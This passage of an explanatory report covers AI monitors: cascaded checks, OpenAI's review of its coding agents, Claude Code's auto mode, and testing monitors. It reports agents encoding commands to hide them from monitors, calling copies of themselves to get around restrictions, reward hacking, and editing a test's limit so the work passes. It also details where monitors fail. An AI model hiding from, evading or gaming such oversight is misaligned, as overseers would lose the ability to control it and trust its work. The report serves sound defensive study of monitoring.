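| Phi-3, networking | 82 of 98 | 11 | 3 |
| Gemma 2, networking | 89 of 98 | 5 | 6 |

On networking, Gemma 2 started with 89 right answers and only nine wrong ones. It corrected more than half of the wrong answers but still ended up with a lower score, because it changed even more right answers to wrong ones. Phi-3 gained most where it had started with many wrong answers and the other model was better at the subject. When a third model chose the final answers on networking, it corrected seven of Gemma 2's mistakes but replaced nine of its right answers with wrong ones.

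The first version of Dechtiar and colleagues' contract system had the same problem. In 800 runs, it repaired about 33 wrong answers and spoiled about 34 right ones. Its accuracy barely changed, so anyone looking only at accuracy would have thought the repair process did almost nothing. The revised version, which was less likely to replace an answer, repaired about 15 and spoiled about 6.

Kariyappa and Suh got much better results on a narrower task. They had a model draft an answer, check the draft against the operator's instructions and rewrite it if it broke any of them. The instructions were mostly about form, such as which words to avoid or how many bullet points to use. Across three models, this cut violations by 81% to 99%. It also increased the typical response time by 48% in a test with one of them, Gemma 4.

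The same checking process raised false alarms about some requests that didn't conflict with any instruction. Gemma 4 and GPT-5.3 raised none, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised them for 13.9% of requests in the tests of formatting rules and 20.8% in the safety tests. A false alarm doesn't always make the answer worse, because the model decides separately whether to rewrite its draft. For Gemma 4, the share of harmless requests that it answered acceptably fell only from 98.40% to 98.26%. Kariyappa and Suh report this figure only for Gemma 4, which raised almost no false alarms, so it is weak evidence about how false alarms affect Claude's answers.

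### Calculating the net benefit

Whether automatic repair is worthwhile depends on how many faults it removes and how many it adds. As in the formula for precision, $N$ is the number of claims, $\pi$ the share that are faulty, $R$ the monitor's recall and $F$ its false-positive rate. The repairer fixes a share $s$ of the faulty claims that it receives and spoils a share $h$ of the correct ones. The net number of faults removed is

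$$N\,[\,\pi R s - (1-\pi) F h\,]$$

In this example, a monitor checks 10,000 claims, 5% of which are faulty, and catches 80% of the faults. The repairer fixes half of the faulty claims that are flagged. It also spoils 40% of the correct claims that are flagged, because it treats every flag as correct and searches for something to change. The table compares the results at two false-positive rates.

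| | 10% false positives | 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty claims flagged | 400 | 400 |
| Faults repaired | 200 | 200 |
| Correct claims flagged | 950 | 95 |
| Correct claims spoiled | 380 | 38 |
| Net faults removed | −180 | +162 |

The company starts with 500 faulty claims and ends with 680 using the noisier monitor, or 338 using the other. The break-even false-positive rate is about 5.3%. If only 1% of the claims were faulty, the break-even rate would fall to about 1%, and even the better monitor would bring almost no net benefit. These totals treat every fault as equally bad. A company that considers a new payment error worse than an existing one would need an even lower false-positive rate.

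The company can improve the result by making the repairer less likely to change correct work, or by checking each change before accepting it. Dechtiar and colleagues tested such a check by replaying the 800 development runs of their revised system with and without it. The check kept the original answer if another model, reading the same evidence independently, had objected to the replacement. It stopped 40 of 46 harmful changes but also blocked 25 of 40 good ones.

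If a check with the same success rates reviewed the expense repairs, the noisier monitor would go from a loss of 180 to a gain of about 25. The more precise monitor's gain would shrink from 162 to about 70, because the check would block 125 good repairs along with 33 bad ones.

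## How deployed systems pass flags from one stage to the next

A company can have another monitor re-examine a flag before anyone blocks an action or repairs a decision. OpenAI and Anthropic both run monitors in sequence this way. A monitor that uses little compute checks most of the traffic, and monitors that use more compute read only what the first one flagged.

### Why the cheap check goes first

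Careful reading takes a lot of computing power. According to Hall and Thompson, METR's investigators of the Hugging Face break-in needed OpenAI to raise their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. A company that monitors its agents continuously has far more to read. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's own estimate for its new monitoring.

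Suppose a quick check costs 0.2p per expense claim and a careful check costs 20p. The quick check has 98% recall and the careful one 90%, and both have a false-positive rate of 5%. The table shows the results for 100,000 claims, 1% of them faulty, if the two checks make errors independently.

| | Quick check only | Careful check only | Quick, then careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98% | 90% | 88.2% |
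| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Catches | 980 | 900 | 882 |
| False alarms | 4,950 | 4,950 | 248 |
| Precision | 17% | 15% | 78% |
| Cost | £200 | £20,000 | £1,386 |

In the last column, a claim is flagged only if both checks flag it, so the rates multiply: 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.882 for faulty claims and 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 for sound ones. The careful check reads only the 5,930 claims that the quick check flagged, so the bill is much smaller than £20,000.

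The sequence misses 98 more faults than the quick check alone but raises about 4,700 fewer false alarms. It is the better choice as long as a miss is less than about 48 times as bad as a false alarm. If wrong payments are worse than that, people should review all 5,930 flags, provided they can stay attentive.

The quick check needs high recall because claims it doesn't flag never reach the careful check. Its false alarms matter less, since they mostly add to the careful check's workload. Adding another check with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would cut false alarms to about 12 but lower recall to 79%.

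### When both checks make the same mistake

Multiplying the two rates is justified only if the careful check does as well on the claims it receives as it does on claims in general. Without that assumption, the formulas are

$$R = R_1 \times R_{2|1} \qquad F = F_1 \times F_{2|1}$$

where $R_1$ and $F_1$ are the quick check's recall and false-positive rate, and $R_{2|1}$ and $F_{2|1}$ are the careful check's rates on claims that the quick check has already flagged.

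Suppose both monitors wrongly believe that the meal allowance excludes drinks, and 1% of sound claims include drinks. Both monitors flag all of these claims, so even if their other errors are independent, the combined false-positive rate rises from 0.25% to about 1.2%. The sequence raises 1,150 false alarms instead of 248, and precision falls from 78% to 43%. In the worst case, both monitors flag the same 5% of sound claims, and the careful check removes no false alarms.

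With these two monitors, overlapping misses have little effect on recall, but they are harder to discover. Recall must be between 88% and 90% however the monitors' errors are related, and it is highest when the careful check misses everything that the quick check misses. The quick check passes 20 faulty claims. If the company gave the careful check everything that the quick check had passed, and the errors were independent, the careful check would find 18 of the 20. If both monitors missed the same kinds of error, it might find none, and the company could conclude that the quick check was missing nothing.

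Using the same model for both checks makes them more likely to make the same mistakes, as METR found when its second analysis agent shared the first one's bias. A different model doesn't help if both models lack the same information. If neither monitor can see that a manager approved a client dinner, both will flag the dinner.

### OpenAI's review of its own coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described a system that monitors the coding agents its staff use. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system used GPT-5.4 Thinking to review each session within 30 minutes after it ended. The monitor read the agent's reasoning and tool calls, looked for behaviour that conflicted with the user's intent or company rules, and sent suspicious cases to people for review. It had reviewed tens of millions of interactions, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment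 Risks*.

The monitor caught agents that encoded commands to hide them from other monitors, and agents that called copies of themselves to get around restrictions. OpenAI found no sabotage or deliberate underperformance. The monitor also flagged everything that employees reported on their own. That is encouraging, but it doesn't give the miss rate on real traffic, because employees can report only what they notice.

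OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (late October 2026) describes a longer sequence. It starts with probes on the worker's internal activations, followed by a model that reviews the record, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and finally a human response.

*Rogue AI agents* explains that OpenAI's probes inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass on anything concerning. The model computes these activations anyway, so a small classifier can check them with little extra compute. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) supports this approach. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built probes that detect the hacking as it happens.

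A probe like Goodfire's may not catch honest mistakes. The expense worker that misread the meal limit was applying the policy as it had read it, so there may be no internal sign of cheating to detect. If the probe doesn't flag the record, a reviewer who knows the policy well never sees it. Also sending the reviewer a random sample of unflagged records would catch a few such mistakes and help the company estimate how many the probes miss.

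A probe's score also doesn't explain what went wrong. A model that reads the record can identify the error, such as the worker applying the £40 limit to each meal. An agent that investigates can also open the policy and check whether the worker made the same mistake on other claims. Each step takes more computation than the one before, so it makes sense to run each one on fewer records.

The volume of traffic helps explain why OpenAI has so many stages. If each stage wrongly flags 5% of the faultless records it receives and passes on only what it flags, 10 million faultless records would produce 500,000 false alarms after one stage and 25,000 after two.

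| Number of stages | False alarms left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 25,000 |
| 3 | 1,250 |
| 4 | about 60 |

People could read 60 false alarms in a day or two. But these figures again assume independent errors, which is optimistic. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) notes that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so several stages may flag the same harmless behaviour. OpenAI has also used older models as additional monitors, which could help if they make different errors.

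In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, outside testers Rein and Kaufman (2026) found gaps in the system as it stood in July 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the gaps affecting production, though METR has not checked this.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's auto mode checks a coding agent's commands before they run, replacing the usual permission requests to the user. It has been the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's non-enterprise plans since August 2026.

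Fixed rules let many actions through without calling a model. The agent may read and search files freely, and it may edit files inside the project, where the user can review the changes later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the monitor, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the version Anthropic first described. The monitor first answers yes or no without reasoning. If it decides to block the action, it gets the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully. Using the same input saves money because the software can reuse most of the processing from the first reading.

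Going by the rates Anthropic published for each stage, the careful reading upheld about 5% of the quick reading's wrong blocks and about 89% of its correct ones, close to the 5% and 90% in the expense example. Anthropic doesn't report whether the careful reading would have blocked the actions that the quick one allowed, so we can't tell whether the two readings' errors are independent.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent then overwrites the code's history, which the user never mentioned. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

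#### What the monitor doesn't see

The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they might persuade the monitor to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved the command. In Krishnan's experiment, careful-sounding replies made some monitors drop correct objections, which suggests that the worry is reasonable.

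Anthropic also removes the results of the agent's commands, such as the contents of files and web pages, from the monitor's input, so that instructions an attacker plants there can't affect the monitor. A separate probe scans the results before the agent reads them and adds a warning for the agent if something looks like planted instructions.

Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs for the monitor. When the monitor could also read the agent's explanations and the results, it did worse on dangerous actions from real sessions. When it saw only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

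Neither the quick reading nor the careful one includes the results, so both can miss the same errors. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123. The monitor can't tell whether the agent looked up the right job or invented the ID. Anthropic accepts this limitation because hiding the results protects against planted instructions.

Some of the later improvements came from giving the monitor more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work that a command would destroy. Anthropic added this information after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones had worked. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version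 had caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

#### How well it works

Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to its paid testers. It allowed the other 116, and the testers refused only 6 of those. At their overall refusal rate of 13.6%, they would have refused about 16. The commands that the monitor missed were evidently harder for people to recognise as dangerous too, so a person like these testers, reviewing commands after the monitor, would have caught very few of them.

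Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence, because people choose their own mode and may use auto mode for different work. Anthropic's safety systems may also flag the two kinds of session for different reasons.

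In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of the 720 planted-instruction attacks on each Claude model succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models without a monitor, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. The effect of a monitor was clearer for OpenAI's Codex, where 19% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with full access and 5.8% succeeded with Codex's own automatic reviewer on. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

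BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports much less favourable results from a stress test of auto mode with 128 scenarios. Auto mode failed to stop 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority, a miss rate of 81%, and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. Claude Opus labelled the actions, and people checked its labels. The scenarios were built to put pressure on the system, so these rates don't contradict Anthropic's figures from ordinary traffic.

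Among the actions that the rules sent to the monitor, the miss rate was 70.3%, which works back to 64 misses out of 91. The other 51 misses were actions that the fixed rules had let through without asking the monitor. Stricter rules could have prevented those misses where a better model couldn't, but they would also have required checking many more harmless edits.

### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

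Auto mode has to decide before each command runs, while OpenAI's March system waited until the session was over. Waiting lets a monitor read the whole record, including the consequences of each action, and doesn't slow the worker down. But by then, some damage can't be undone. At Anthropic, auto mode stopped an agent that was about to shut down hundreds of processors in the middle of training runs. A review half an hour after the session might have shown why the work was lost, but it couldn't have restored it.

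Elkan's cost rule can take this into account. Let $L$ be the damage that a bad action would do, $v$ the share of it that a flag can still prevent, and $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of a false alarm. If $p$ is the probability that the action is bad, flagging it is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + vL}$$

$v$ is 1 when a flag blocks the action. When a flag leads to a later review, $v$ depends on the fault. For example, a company can recover most of a wrong expense payment from the employee's next pay, but it can't make a password secret again after an agent has published it.

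Suppose a bad action would do £1,000 of damage. If a blocked agent tries another way, at a cost of 10p, blocking is worthwhile for any action with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being bad. If a later review costs £5 of someone's time and could prevent half of the damage, flagging is worthwhile only for actions with more than about a 1 in 100 chance. So when a false alarm only makes the agent retry, a blocking monitor can use a much lower threshold.

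That holds only while false alarms are rare enough for the agent to finish its work. The quick reading alone wrongly stops 8.5% of harmless actions, so an agent would reach auto mode's limit of twenty blocks in a session after about 235 checked actions on average. Adding the careful reading would raise that average to about 5,000, making the system usable for agents that run for hours.

A false-positive rate of 0.4% would still be far too high for a system that sent every flag to a person. On 10 million faultless records, it would produce 40,000 false alarms, which would take nearly 6,700 hours to review at ten minutes each. The first stage of a system for later review can raise many false alarms, because they only use more computation. But by the time flags reach people, the false-positive rate has to be much lower than a blocking monitor needs.

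Blocking and later review can also each catch problems the other misses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* includes both blocking safeguards and monitoring. Anthropic points out that a monitor like auto mode's can stop a dangerous command even if the agent has hidden its reasons, while a monitor that reads the reasoning trace can find bad intent behind commands that look harmless.

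## How monitors are tested

Tests of Claude Code's auto mode have found miss rates from 7%, on Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, to 81%, in a stress test of actions that exceeded the agent's authority. Anthropic changed the monitor between some of these tests, and the tests also used different faults and different criteria for what the monitor should have stopped.

### Choosing the faults

Testers can collect faults that workers committed on their own, or plant faults themselves. Natural faults are the kind a monitor will encounter in use, but they are scarce, and a collection of them, such as the reward hacking in MALT, includes only those somebody noticed. The test leaves out unnoticed faults, which the monitor might also miss, so its measured recall may be too high.

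Testers can plant faults in an AI's logs, which gives them as many faults as they need in known places. Apollo Research's *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026) describes inserting faults into real coding-agent logs, using a library of more than 40 fault types, some based on real incidents and others on theoretical concerns. Planted faults may be easier to find than the monitored AI's own, because they can conflict with the rest of the log.

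Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* that planted cases are only stand-ins for the behaviour a monitor will face. A developer who quotes a miss rate from planted cases therefore needs a separate argument that they are representative, and the researchers consider it an open problem to make that argument convincingly. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful planted attacks, depending on how the attacks had been produced.

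OpenAI tests its internal monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic. The recorded incidents are real, but a monitor that developers improved in response to an incident will naturally do well on it.

### Deciding what counts as a fault

In some tests, software can check what the worker did, so nobody has to judge it. In SHUSHCAST, a prototype test by METR, the worker gets a main task and a side task that it has to complete discreetly. The monitor sees only the main task's instructions and the worker's record. A program can then check whether the worker completed the side task.

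But the monitor may have had good reason not to object. Some of METR's side tasks are harmless, such as counting the fruits in a list, and a worker can do most of such a task in its reasoning. A monitor that can't see this reasoning may see only a number in a notes file. METR doubts that even a very capable monitor should be expected to flag this. In other runs, the monitor noticed the odd behaviour but excused it. GPT-4o saw a worker download and run a tool for finding security holes, but reasoned that this might help with the main task of extracting a password.

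When no program can check for the fault, testers often have another AI label the records. Apollo Research points out that this is circular, since testers need a good monitor to make the labels for building one. It suggests giving the labelling model information that the tested monitor won't have, such as which fault someone inserted, or far more computing time and tools. Either should improve the labels, but if all the labelling models overlook a natural fault, a monitor that passes that record will still be scored as correct.

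As in the physics study, labellers disagree even more about where a fault begins than about whether there is one. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) had two AI models mark the message at which an agent first committed to something harmful. The models chose the same message in 27 of 40 records.

### What the monitor sees, and what it should pass

A test can make a monitor look better by giving it information it won't have in use, such as the correct answers supplied in the physics study. Access to the worker's reasoning can also raise the results. METR's monitors caught an average of 52% of GPT-5's successful side tasks in SHUSHCAST without the reasoning trace and 80% with it, so the 80% figure would mislead a company that sees only its worker's actions.

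The result also depends on which faultless records are used, because monitors flag odd but legitimate ones more often than routine ones. Pramod and colleagues tested this with near misses. They took records of agents carrying out harmful requests, cut each one where the agent first commits to harm, and had the agent refuse instead. On most models, monitors set to allow 10% false alarms on ordinary harmless records flagged 28% to 48% of these refusals.

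Whether those flags are false alarms depends on the monitor's job. If the job is to catch the agent misbehaving, they are false alarms, because the agent behaved well. But a company looking for customers who misuse its agent might want them.

Testers can also inflate a score by choosing the threshold after seeing the results. Pramod and colleagues did this for one of their timing measures. When they instead set the threshold beforehand, using separate records, the scores for monitors built on Gemma 4 fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

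### Measures that rank monitors differently

Suppose a company tests two monitors on 100 faulty expense claims and 1,000 correct ones. Each monitor gives every claim a suspicion rating of high, medium or low.

| | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A, faulty claims | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| Monitor A, faultless claims | 10 | 40 | 950 |
| Monitor B, faulty claims | 80 | 5 | 15 |
| Monitor B, faultless claims | 5 | 45 | 950 |

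The company can flag everything rated medium or high, or only what is rated high.

| Measure | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Flagging medium and high: false-positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Recall | 98% | 85% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| g-mean² | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Flagging only high: false-positive rate | 1% | 0.5% |
| Recall | 50% | 80% |
| Precision if 1% of claims are faulty | 34% | 62% |

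Monitor A has the higher AUROC and does better on every measure at the looser threshold. But if the company can accept false alarms on at most 1% of its faultless claims, Monitor B catches 30 more of the 100 faults and raises half as many false alarms. AUROC doesn't show this because it averages over all thresholds, including many that the company would never use.

Balanced accuracy and g-mean² describe a monitor's performance at one threshold, but they give a percentage point of recall about the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. When 99% of records are faultless, a point of specificity affects 99 times as many records as a point of recall. Precision at a realistic base rate accounts for this but ignores misses, so a monitor that flagged only one claim, correctly, would have a precision of 100% even if it missed every other error.

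METR and Pramod et al. both report recall at a fixed false-positive rate, 5% in SHUSHCAST and 10% in the misuse benchmark. This measure is useful to a company that knows how many false alarms it can handle, if it would use that rate in practice.

Pramod and colleagues avoid the F1 score, an average of precision and recall, because it changes with the share of faulty records in the test. The noisy monitor from the earlier expense example, with 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, has an F1 of 0.90 when 20% of claims are faulty and 0.28 when 1% are. To compare how easy different workers are to monitor, Guan and colleagues adapted g-mean². They rejected F1 and accuracy because workers that misbehave at different rates would get different scores even if the monitor's recall and specificity were the same for each.

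None of these measures depends on where the monitor placed its flag. Pramod and colleagues studied conversations in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests that look innocent. In one, an agent commits at message 25 to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it sends the stolen passwords to the attacker. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong, and one at message 71 would be too late to stop it. Their timing score therefore counts a flag only if it comes between the first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal.

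| Monitor | AUROC | Recall at up to 10% false positives | Flag placed in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the whole conversation so far | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Extracts suspicious passages, then judges those | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

The first monitor scores slightly higher on AUROC and recall but much lower on timing. Much of the timing gap comes from a strict scoring rule. The monitor often flagged the user's message just before the agent's harmful reply, and these flags received no credit. A company that wants to stop the agent might be happy with such early flags.

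A test may also be too easy to rank monitors by any measure. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails* argues that current models have saturated the existing benchmarks, because having a language model read the trace is often enough to do well on them.

### Proving a low false-positive rate

A monitor that raises no false alarms on 100 faultless records may still have a false-positive rate of nearly 3%. If its true rate is $F$ and the records are independent, the probability of seeing no false alarms in $n$ records is $(1-F)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

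$$(1-F)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad F \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. To support a claim that the false-alarm rate is at most 0.1%, a company needs to run the monitor on about 3,000 faultless records with no false alarms. If the monitor raises one or two, the company needs more records.

| Claimed maximum rate | Records needed with no false alarms | With one | With two |
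|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

A monitor that barely meets the target will usually fail such a test. Even a monitor with a true rate of 0.05%, half the claimed maximum, has only about a 22% chance of processing 3,000 records without a false alarm. The company should plan for a larger test unless it expects the monitor's true rate to be far below the claimed maximum.

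Published tests are often much smaller than this. In the physics study, Fable 5 wrongly flagged about five of some 130 sound solutions, a false-positive rate of 3.9%. The true rate for solutions like these could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

The formula assumes that records are independent, but false alarms tend to cluster in particular runs, so 3,000 steps from 60 runs don't count as 3,000 independent records. A test needs 3,000 runs to support a claim about whole runs.

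Labelling errors matter more when the false-positive rate is low. Suppose 15 of the 3,000 records labelled faultless contain a fault that the labellers missed. A monitor that caught all 15 and made no mistakes would still appear to have a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Testers can correct this by rechecking only the records that the monitor flagged.

### Estimating misses in live traffic

Nobody can count the misses in live traffic directly, because no one reviews the records that the monitor passes. A company can estimate the number of misses by having people check a random sample of those records. Suppose the monitor passes 100,000 expense claims, and reviewers find 2 faults in a sample of 5,000. The sample is a twentieth of the total, so the estimate is 2 × 20, or 40 missed faults.

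A count of 2 faults is very imprecise. The 95% interval for the average count in samples like this runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, so the monitor could have missed anywhere from about 5 to 145 faults. If people have confirmed 160 faults among the monitor's flags and it missed an estimated 40, its estimated recall is 160 / (160 + 40), or 80%, but the interval runs from about 52% to 97%. Getting this rough estimate would take more than 800 hours at ten minutes a claim. Even if the sample contained no faults, the monitor could still have missed up to 60.

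The company can estimate missed faults more precisely with the same effort by checking suspicious claims more often. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 unflagged claims scored just below the threshold. Reviewers could check 2,500 of these and 2,500 of the other 90,000. Each fault found in the first group would then stand for 4 faults, and each one found in the second for 36. If the monitor's scores are any good, most of the missed faults will be in the first group, where the estimate is more precise. But even if reviewers find no faults in the second group, up to 108 could remain there, among the claims the monitor scored as least suspicious.

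Reviewers miss faults too. If they recognise only 80% of the faults they read and they found 2, the estimate is 2.5 faults in the sample and 50 in total. The company could measure the share they recognise by slipping claims with known faults into the sample. Another AI could read the claims first to save time, but with a 1% false-positive rate it would raise about 50 false alarms on the 5,000 claims, and people would have to pick out the 2 real faults.

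### Objections to monitorability tests

Researchers who worked with OpenAI's released monitorability tests in 2026 consider them a valuable step but found problems with the intervention, process and outcome tests.

Some intervention tests add a hint to each question. A question is useless if the hint has too little effect on it, partly because the monitor can then succeed too easily. Say a worker gives the hinted answer 30% of the time without the hint and 31% with it. The hint explains only one in 31 of those answers, so a monitor that flags one in 31 gets a perfect recall score. OpenAI therefore filters these questions out, but this can leave very few. When the researchers tried three small DeepSeek models on 90 competition maths questions, on average only 19% to 24% of the questions passed the filter. On a set of 500 easier maths problems, only 3% to 5% passed.

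The questions that pass also differ between workers, so two workers' scores on the same test may be hard to compare. More questions would pass with a stronger hint, but a hint that sways one worker may barely affect another.

Process tests, in which the monitor looks for a known route to the correct answer, measure recall. They don't measure false alarms, because when a worker gets the answer wrong, nobody knows whether it avoided the known routes or tried one and made a mistake. If a worker finds a new valid route, the monitor also appears to have missed something.

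The outcome tests are closest to real misbehaviour, but their labels can be wrong. OpenAI makes some coding tasks "impossible" by taking a reference solution and demanding one that is several times shorter or faster. If the worker passes every test, the suite labels its solution as cheating. In one task, the reference solution had 1,317 characters and the limit was 96, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid solution with 93. A monitor that correctly judged this solution to be honest would be marked down for missing a cheat.

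A stricter limit causes a different problem. When the limit was 20 characters for a task whose reference solution had 456, the same model treated the limit as a typo, changed it to 2,000 in the test file and wrote a working program. The researchers lean towards calling this cheating, but they note that the model had no way to ask what the user meant.

To see how much the labels matter, the researchers rebuilt the tests from OpenAI's instructions, and one of them read every run in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed all the checks. In the strictest version of the speed test, the model passed in 14 of 125 runs, all with genuine solutions. On the tests of program length, the monitor's score rose by about 17 percentage points when the researchers counted only cheating without a reasonable excuse. The samples are small and come from one model and one reader, but they show that the labels can change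 the score considerably.

This error could also distort comparisons over time. A more capable worker will find more genuine solutions to the "impossible" tasks, so its monitorability score could fall even if its reasoning is as easy to read as before.

The researchers' broadest objection is that only the outcome tests require the monitor to find misbehaviour. The other tests measure how well a worker reports what influenced it or spells out its steps. The researchers would like companies to share records of real misconduct, but doubt they will.

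Guan and colleagues had acknowledged many of these weaknesses, and their rules drop a dataset if fewer than 10% of its questions pass the filter. This removes the least reliable scores but doesn't make the remaining ones comparable between workers. OpenAI has promised to publish results from the suite for its future reasoning models, and has added results for several older models to their documentation. Flaws in the labels will therefore affect a growing number of published scores.

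### Testing a developer's claims from inside

Outsiders usually can't audit live traffic or check which agents a company monitors. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, finds that too little information is public to judge how well Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their internal agents. For instance, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but later filters can discard a flag before any person sees it.

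monika_j and Hobbhahn, writing in November 2026 about work at Apollo Research, propose that independent evaluators work inside the company and test its claims about its monitors. Their proposal concerns whether anyone would notice an agent subverting a monitor, and whether the company would disclose the incident properly. It leaves out sandboxes and blocking. The first three of its six claims are:

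1. Coverage: monitors run wherever the company uses its models internally.
2. Capability: if an AI began running inside the company without authorisation, the monitors would detect it.
3. Trust: the company has monitors that it can trust.

To test the first claim, an evaluator could compare the company's records of all its agents' activity with the list of what the monitors read, and look for activity missing from the list. Rein and Kaufman did a similar exercise at OpenAI, where they spent much of their three weeks estimating what share of the agents' computation was monitored. They could read OpenAI's code and its monitors' prompts, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. GovAI recommends that companies publish this share for each type of use, which would reveal any type that goes unmonitored despite a high average.

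Testing the second claim requires planted cases that go through the whole system. GovAI asks for the share of planted cases that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. It says the first two figures are informative only if the planted cases resemble real ones. If monitors read 95% of agent activity and flag 90% of the bad runs in it, later filters keep 90% of those flags, and reviewers escalate 90% of what they receive, the company would act on about 69% of bad runs, although its monitor's recall is 90%. This calculation assumes that bad runs are as common in monitored activity as elsewhere, so the share would be lower if an agent looked for gaps in monitoring and misbehaved there.

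An evaluator inside the company could also review recorded incidents and audit a random sample of unflagged runs. One serious missed incident could disprove the claim that the monitors detect everything, though no number of these checks would prove it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) takes this approach to developers' safety claims in general, with evaluators trying to verify or falsify each one. It warns that such evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if the company ignores their findings.

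Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a first trial, now under way, in which six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. Among other things, they will examine whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about subverting its developers' control. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it sells a monitoring product and would be an obvious candidate for more evaluations of this kind.

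GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter and continuous assessments that cover the monitoring of internal agents. Continuous access would let evaluators repeat their tests when a company changes a model or a monitor, since the miss rate they measured before the change may no longer hold.
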